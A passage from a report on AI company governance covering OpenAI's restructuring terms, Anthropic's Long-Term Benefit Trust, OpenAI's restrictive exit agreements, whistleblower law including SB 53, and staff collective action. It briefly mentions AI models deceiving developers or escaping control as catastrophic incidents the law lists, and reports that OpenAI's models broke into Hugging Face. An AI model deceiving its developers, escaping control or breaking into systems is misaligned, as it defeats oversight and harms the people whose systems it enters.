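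Musk said he would appeal. The case still included competition claims, which the judge had set aside for a second phase, so before he could appeal, he needed her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, or he had to wait for the whole case to finish. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), he asked for a separate judgment the day after the verdict, but by mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had sent the parties to mediation over the entire dispute. Some reports have confused Musk's planned appeal with one that xAI did file, over alleged theft of trade secrets. Musk's own appeal would face an obstacle because higher courts rarely overturn a finding about what somebody knew.

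### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general to accept its restructuring. Their right to object, unlike Musk's, did not depend on having given OpenAI money, and they could use it before the restructuring happened. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

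The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms Jennings announced cover control of the company, safety and reporting.

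The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power does not depend on how many shares the Foundation owns, so the Foundation keeps control even as new investors dilute its holding. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the normal rule for a public benefit corporation, which would let them weigh the two against each other.

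The Foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

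Of all the promises AI companies have made so far, this one comes closest to an effective way of making a company stop. It lets a body other than management decide whether the company should stop and gives that body a legal right to the relevant information, whereas the Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks leave the decision to management.

However, the body is less separate from the company than it looks. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Jennings's terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. So a large majority of the Foundation's directors may still be supervising themselves. The Foundation's wealth also consists mostly of OpenAI shares. If halting an important model reduced the value of $200 billion in shares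 by a tenth, the Foundation would have $20 billion less to spend on its charitable work. Its directors might sincerely believe that releasing the model would serve the mission better.

If OpenAI ignored an order from the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. If the Foundation failed to act, an attorney general could go to court to protect its charitable purpose. Shareholders have a narrower right under Delaware law, which lets them sue to make the directors of a public benefit corporation balance its different interests. To sue, they need 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The directors will usually win such a case if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible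 person could defend. Staff and the public have no right to sue under the terms.

An attorney general also has to find out that something is wrong. The terms Jennings announced do not require the committee to publish its decisions. If the committee approved a model it should have stopped, its own members and OpenAI's staff would be best placed to know.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It is a public benefit corporation, and in September 2023 it announced another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic said the number would rise in stages to a majority of the board within four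 years.

Under the terms Anthropic described then, a supermajority of shareholders can change or remove the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its announcement, so readers could not tell whether a few big investors would be enough. The company and some long-standing shareholders can take legal action to enforce the Trust's terms, but the public cannot.

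The Trust has used its power to choose directors, including Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a model, and as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were management's decisions. So nobody has seen the arrangement work in a serious disagreement. This doesn't prove that the Trust is weak, because directors who know that the trustees could replace them may behave differently, and the trustees may have seen no reason to intervene.

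The trustees do not get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, which makes them more independent than the Foundation's directors, but they have less direct power over a particular model. OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, while the Trust generally has to act through the board, except where the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires its approval. A model could be released long before the Trust had changed the directors. Investors can also override the Trust, and no public official is responsible for stepping in if they do.

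### What a mission in the company's structure can enforce

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to withdraw its pause pledge. OpenAI could not drop its nonprofit's control so easily because the attorneys general could have taken it to court, which is probably a large part of why it changed its plan. A mission in a company's legal structure can also give named people the power to stop a release before it does harm, whereas a court would normally hear a claim over a public pledge only afterwards, if at all.

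But those people still have to use their power despite pressure not to. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, yet it reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The directors' legal rights had not changed, but the company would no longer have been worth controlling if they had kept him out.

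The structure works best when the duty is specific. An attorney general would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had stopped benefiting humanity, and much easier to prove that it had released a model after the committee ordered it not to. The 20 per cent pledge could have been just as easy to enforce if OpenAI had agreed with Delaware to use a stated amount of computing power for safety research each year and to report the total. Jennings's office could then have asked for the records in 2024 and compared the total with the agreed amount.

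## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower rules that followed

Contracts that stop employees from speaking out after they leave weaken a developer's safety promises, because those employees are often the only people who could report a breach. When the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about the company. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for the news site Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars.

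### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI sent a departing employee a letter and a contract called a General Release. In the copies Vox published (OpenAI, 2024), the letter gave her 60 days to sign a release of claims if she wanted to keep her vested units, the stake in the company she had already earned. But the contract lapsed if she didn't sign it within seven days.

| Term | What the employee agreed to |
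|---|---|
| Release of claims | To give up nearly every legal claim she had against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing |
| Non-disparagement | To make no disparaging or derogatory statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date |
| Secrecy | Never to reveal the terms, except to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| Confidentiality | To keep OpenAI's private information secret unless its chief operating officer agreed in writing |
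| Penalty | To let OpenAI recover her vested units and its legal fees if it proved that she had broken the terms |
| Disputes | To go to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of a court |

In return she kept the units she had already earned and got nothing else.

A true statement can be disparaging, so an accurate account of a skipped safety test might have broken the agreement. The secrecy term also made it hard for the employee to explain her silence. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The published version only bans revealing the terms, but the difference is small in practice, because saying "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" reveals a term. The employee was also liable if her mother mentioned that promise to a neighbour.

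A second Vox article described how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign its exit agreements. When one asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing could affect their equity. Most people signed. When one man refused and took legal advice, OpenAI changed the threat and wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers.

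OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for tender offers, which were occasional sales arranged by the company. A former employee excluded from every tender offer would still own her units but might be unable to sell them for many years. OpenAI could therefore punish someone severely and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

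OpenAI based these threats on the agreements for the holding companies that managed staff equity. According to Vox, the agreements let the company choose who took part in tender offers and reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed them on 10 April 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated the same day, states on its title page that the company's mission of safe and beneficial AI takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

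Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its exit agreement. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. When a user called simeon_c started a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether funders should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing the internal facts behind it.

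### What OpenAI took back

On 18 May, the day after Piper's report, Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. His signature on the holding-company agreements makes it harder to believe that he didn't know, though chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose name was on the exit letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

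On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. According to CNBC, it promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the terms against disparaging the company or soliciting its staff. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. The promise about vested units should also have covered Kokotajlo's.

OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception may matter even if it covers few people, because senior employees are the most likely both to have negotiated a mutual clause and to know something important.

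Confidentiality duties and the waiver of legal claims do not appear in press accounts of the release. OpenAI also had not yet promised to let critics take part in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

Still, within six days of the first report, OpenAI gave up a term it had used for about five years, although no court had ordered it to. Vox's sources described an intense backlash among current staff, whose own shares had been at risk.

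### Which terms might a court have enforced?

No court ruled on whether the agreement was valid, but its ban on criticism was clearly open to challenge. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something in return. OpenAI offered the employee her own vested units, and letting someone keep what she already owns is generally not consideration.

OpenAI could have replied that she never owned the units outright, because her original grant required her to sign a release when she left. That reply is reasonable for the release of claims but much weaker for the other terms, since agreeing not to sue a company is very different from agreeing never to criticise it. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued on similar grounds that the agreement was completely unenforceable. Its author had not seen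 the contracts or researched California law, but the published papers support the point about the missing payment.

An employee could also have argued that she signed under duress. She had a week to make a decision that might affect most of her wealth, and the company refused requests for more time. But the release includes a statement that she signed voluntarily and either had a lawyer or chose not to have one. A judge could disregard that statement, but the employee would have to explain why she signed it.

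Under federal law, a worker aged 40 or over who gives up age-discrimination claims must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement, seven more to change her mind after signing, and something of value beyond what the employer already owes her. The seven-day release covers those claims. OpenAI may have had another version for older staff, but for anyone 40 or over who signed this one, the waiver of age-discrimination claims was almost certainly void.

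California's rules on exit agreements are stricter than most. An employer must give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, so a seven-day deadline is long enough only if no public holiday falls within it. The employer cannot stop the employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause that covers workplace conditions must include a sentence to that effect. OpenAI's release has no such sentence, and its closest provision is an exception for sexual harassment and abuse. California also forbids employers to make staff sign a release to receive wages they have earned, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's units counted as wages.

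Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. In a 2023 case about a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks that law just by offering an exit agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. An appeals court later upheld the result without endorsing the whole rule. These rights do not cover supervisors, and they do little for someone whose complaint is about the product. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but did not mention their pay dispute. A researcher who says that a model is dangerous to the public may also lack protection.

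Reports to regulators had the best protection. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, has had a rule forbidding anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. OpenAI's release let employees give information to government agencies, but they had to waive any money they might recover as a result and promptly tell the human resources department if an agency ordered them to disclose something. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that let staff report to agencies but made them give up any reward. OpenAI could argue that its waiver covered money from OpenAI rather than SEC rewards, but the wording is broad enough to make an employee doubt that.

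An employee had fairly good protection if she complained to an agency about a breach of the law. But if she told a newspaper that a legal model was dangerous, her main defense was that OpenAI had given her nothing in return for her silence.

### How a void term can still silence people

Suppose a former employee's units are worth $2 million, and a lawyer tells her she has a 90 per cent chance of beating the non-disparagement clause. If she speaks, her expected loss is $200,000, plus months of worry, and she gains nothing for herself. Many people would stay silent at those odds, especially if the units were most of what they owned.

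The other terms increased the risk. Under the release, whoever lost a dispute had to pay both sides' lawyers. Arbitration is private, so if one former employee had won, the others might never have heard of it. The secrecy term stopped them from discussing the agreement with each other. OpenAI could enforce its threat without suing by leaving a critic out of the next tender offer, and she would have had to start the case herself.

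People also tend to avoid a whole subject when they are unsure what they are allowed to say about it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that people who had signed confidentiality agreements usually shared almost nothing about the organisation, because they did not want to work out what was allowed. Another, who had signed at least three ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, thought such agreements were perfectly reasonable but objected to secret non-disparagement agreements because outsiders may take a person's silence as a good sign. This secrecy harms the public because, if ten researchers leave a company and none of them complains, outsiders can't tell whether they were satisfied or had signed something.

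### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), in which they asked companies to commit to four principles. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

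1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and others must be able to verify that the process really is anonymous.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
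4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let staff take concerns to the public until the company has an adequate anonymous process for raising them. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge a risk, or publish a detail that helped a rival or a hacker. The signatories agreed that staff should release no more than necessary, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists.

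In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, separated trade secrets, which would help someone copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An email in which a manager tells the testers to hurry would be confidential but not a trade secret. If a company's contracts treat the two alike, the terms that legitimately protect its technology also protect it from embarrassment.

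One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate whether the company had illegally stopped staff from speaking out about the risks of its technology. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a letter of 1 July, written on their behalf, which referred to a formal complaint they had already filed.

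The whistleblowers' letter reached Senator Chuck Grassley, who has campaigned against restrictive agreements for more than a decade. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and asked for copies of any revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Requiring staff to ask permission before contacting a regulator would be a serious problem under the SEC's rule. The SEC is not publicly known to have penalised OpenAI over the agreements.

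### Dangers that break no law

The complaint had to be about investors and contracts because whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI model was mostly legal in the United States in 2024. California's main statute protects an employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something she reasonably believes breaks a law or regulation. If she had found in 2024 that her company was about to release a model without finishing tests of whether it could help with biological weapons, the company might have broken its promise to the White House, but she could not have pointed to a statute it had violated.

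Reporting the danger as a securities violation would have been possible but awkward. She would have needed evidence that the company had misled investors about its testing. She would also have had to go to the SEC, because the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, does not protect whistleblowers who complain only to their employer. Another federal law protects workers who report shareholder fraud internally, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities.

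Legislators could deal with this gap by protecting reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that existing whistleblower laws apply to it. California did some of both.

### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. The law defines frontier developers by the amount of computing power used to train a model.

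The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A member of the team that tests for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains models and sees that the tests were faked probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

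SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the law itself. It also protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

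She may take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her own manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists or the public. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. Anonymity may not protect her much if only five people knew about the failed test, which is one reason to have an outside channel as well.

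If the company punishes an employee for making a report, she can sue, ask a judge for an immediate order to stop it, and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Placing this burden on the company helps her considerably, because the company usually holds the evidence about why it dismissed someone.

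California's older whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or to a manager. It would cover the engineer who reports the faked tests if a large developer's published framework promised those tests, because faking them would then break SB 53. The older statute may turn out to matter more than the new provisions, since it covers far more people.

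The law falls well short of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. It provides the anonymous channel inside the company and a route to regulators, but no independent organisation to receive reports. It bans contract terms that block the protected reports, but not non-disparagement clauses in general. Subject to the other limits on such clauses, a developer could still write a contract that allows a former employee to tell the attorney general that a model is dangerous but not to tell a newspaper.

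### The federal bill and the European rules

In May 2025, nine months after his letter to Altman, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties. It would apply nationwide and cover many more people than SB 53, and unlike SB 53, it has no threshold of 50 casualties. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

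The European Union's AI Act extends the protection of the EU's general 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, so for about eight months people could use it without being sure that the directive protected them.

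| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Breaches of the AI Act |
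| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Federal regulators, Congress and managers | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |
| Main remedies | Court orders and lawyers' fees, with a heavy burden of proof on the company | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Remedies under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |
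| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

Unlike SB 53, the European rules require a breach of law. But the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so one that ignores a serious danger is probably breaking the law. Europe also protects a person who goes public if she reported the problem and the authorities did not act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would not deal with it properly. This is close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter. It is less clear how much this helps an employee in San Francisco, since European law may not stop an American employer from dismissing her.

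Under both the federal bill and the European directive, a contract cannot waive the rights they create. Had these rules applied, the departing employee with seven days to sign would have kept her right to make the reports they cover, and she would not have needed to work out whether OpenAI had given her anything in return for signing.

### What companies now promise, and who has spoken

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy lets staff report problems through an anonymous hotline, promises not to retaliate, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. This is a clear improvement on the exit agreements, but OpenAI still runs the internal process, so it investigates itself.

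Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, although the company had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that the company was removing the clauses, that people who had signed one could say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

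These promises are also voluntary, and a company can revise its policy. But they are easier to enforce than a pledge to the public. A former employee whose contract has no non-disparagement clause doesn't depend on the policy. If her contract does have the clause, but she speaks out relying on the company's written promise not to enforce it, a court might well hold the company to that promise.

Former OpenAI staff have become more willing to speak openly. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief supporting Musk, which would have been very risky under the old exit terms. Less is known about whether employees are using their new legal rights. No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known, and the attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027. Some people may have used the anonymous reporting channels without anyone outside hearing of it.

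The best-known departure of 2026 did not depend on any of these laws. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. SB 53 does not protect statements to the public, but he was giving an opinion, which did not require revealing any documents. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so he left with none, and that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

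He was describing a pressure that remains even when a company removes every clause. An employee with $2 million in vested shares loses $200,000 if her criticism lowers the share price by 10%, and no whistleblower law compensates her for that. One critic will rarely move the price that much, but she may still hesitate to attack a company when most of her savings are in its stock. Axios noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with vested stock. So owning shares does not keep everyone quiet, and Coxon himself still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

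## What AI company staff can win by acting together

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company could replace him. Replacing several hundred people at once would be much harder, so employees have more leverage when they act together. Staff at AI companies have made demands together at least five times since 2018, with mixed results.

| Episode | What staff wanted | How many took part | What they could threaten | Result |
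|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract, and a ban on building warfare technology | Nearly 4,000 signed and about a dozen resigned | More resignations and bad publicity | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Sam Altman's return and a new board | Over 700 of about 770 employees signed | A move to Microsoft | Altman returned within five days and most of the directors who had dismissed him left |
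| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | No classified military work | About 600 signed at first, and later about 1,000 | More resignations and bad publicity | Google went ahead |
| Google DeepMind union, 2026 | An end to military uses, and a right to refuse work | 98 per cent backed it in a vote of existing union members | A "research strike" | Google refused voluntary recognition, and staff expect a ballot |
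| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | 1,134 signed at launch | Nothing | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which required nothing of them |

None of these groups set out to make a company keep a safety promise that was still in force. The DeepMind union comes closest, because it wants Google to restore its pledge on weapons.

### Google's two Pentagon contracts

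In September 2017, Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in military drone footage. The press found out the following March. In the letter quoted in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, staff asked Google's chief executive to cancel the project and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Gizmodo (2018) described the resignations that followed as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

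On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. Executives had played it down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. So Google gave up a potentially large business, though more than 700 academics had protested as well as its staff. Staff wanted the contract cancelled immediately, but Google kept working on it until March 2019 and did not rule out other military contracts.

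Google also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The pledge was another voluntary commitment that staff had used their leverage to win, and when that leverage faded, they had no way to stop Google from withdrawing it.

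In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Hundreds of employees objected, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that people once used to organise. In 2024 Google had also fired 28 employees who had protested against a cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

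Refusing had also become riskier. After Anthropic turned down the same terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's staff were asking their company to risk the same treatment while its rivals took the work. OpenAI's employees had a little more success with their company's contract. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the time, and the boycott may have worried him more than his employees' objections.

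### The letter that brought back Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him and his co-founder Greg Brockman to run a new research group. Employees then signed a letter warning that they might follow unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had assured employees of jobs for everyone, and its chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Employees therefore risked very little by signing, and the board had to take seriously the possibility that nearly all of them would leave.

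Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The sale was in doubt while he was gone and went ahead after he returned. No one can know how many people signed out of loyalty, how many for the money and how many because their colleagues had.

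This was the most successful staff action at any AI company, and it defeated the board whose job was to hold OpenAI to its mission. The directors had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them, not of breaking a safety promise, so employees were not opposing a particular safety measure. But OpenAI's investors and largest business partner supported the employees. If staff demanded that OpenAI hold back a profitable model, investors would probably oppose them, and success might reduce the value of the employees' own shares.

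### What leaving costs

Without an offer like Microsoft's, carrying out a threat to resign can be very expensive. Suppose a researcher joins a company with a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years, except that she gets nothing if she leaves in the first six months. (Coxon described a six-month wait at Anthropic, but the other terms are invented.) If she resigns after four months, she forfeits the whole grant, but if she waits two more months, she keeps $500,000 of it, and about $83,000 more vests each month after that.

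Now suppose she stays for a year and the share price triples. She has $3 million in vested shares and $9 million still to vest. A rival would have to offer her $9 million in new shares to replace what she would lose, more than twice her original grant. The faster the company grows, the more she gives up by leaving, and a company that wins the race by cutting corners may grow very fast.

If 100 researchers in her position left together, they would forfeit $900 million. In Gan's racing model, a lab that falls a month behind loses about 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, or nearly $14 billion if it expects $500 billion. So a walkout that set the lab back only a month would lose it about fifteen times as much as the researchers gave up. Even if Gan's figure were several times too high, the researchers would have leverage. But getting 100 people to leave is difficult, because each would rather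 keep her shares and let the others go. A pledge to resign is therefore easier to sign if it takes effect only once enough colleagues have signed too.

Other terms affect how quickly an employee can move:

- **Non-compete terms.** California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce terms that stop people from joining a competitor. British courts can enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had kept some British staff out of rival companies for up to a year, on full pay.
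- **Notice periods.** Most American employees can leave the same day. British contracts often require one to three months' notice, which gives the employer time to find a replacement.
- **Visas.** A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Rivals will readily sponsor a well-known researcher, but that doesn't help her if she wants to leave the industry.
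- **Share sales and flotations.** Staff have a strong reason to keep quiet shortly before a sale. After a flotation, they typically have to wait about six months before selling. Once that ends, those with vested shares can turn them into cash and can better afford to resign.

Automation may weaken staff more than any of these terms do. Inside knowledge will still help someone expose a breach, but a threat to stop work will carry less weight if AI systems can do the work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees said they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable.

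### A union at Google DeepMind

A strike costs staff much less than resignation, because they normally lose some pay but keep their jobs and continue to earn their shares. DeepMind employees have discussed a research strike, in which they would stop doing work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they demand that Google stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

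In May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Google declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson put it, but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. A CWU officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google maintains that it acted in good faith.

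By 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 staff. They can't assume they will win, because the 98 per cent vote in May was among people who had already joined the CWU. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that union supporters at the video game company lost a ballot in November by three to one.

Even if DeepMind staff win union recognition, they might not get a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind considers staff entitled to negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The company is probably right about what it legally has to discuss, since a union that wins recognition through the committee gets bargaining rights over pay, hours and holidays, but Google could agree to discuss more. The right to refuse a project is the demand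 most likely to succeed, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work, whereas a ban on military customers concerns how Google runs its business.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that such legal limits matter little for AI researchers. American labour law protects employees who act together, even without a formal union, but not if they strike over something other than working conditions. The article suggests that companies would still hardly dare to dismiss dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each. This seems right for a few star researchers, but less so for the many engineers around them. DeepMind's staff are also hard to replace, and the company has avoided layoffs for years, yet six months of asking did not persuade Google to recognise their unions, though they have not yet tried a strike.

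### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories was 1,134 at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200.

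The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet and asked nothing of their employers, explaining that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This made the letter easy for people who disagreed about much else to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that one Google signatory thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so the letter put little pressure on the leaders of those companies.

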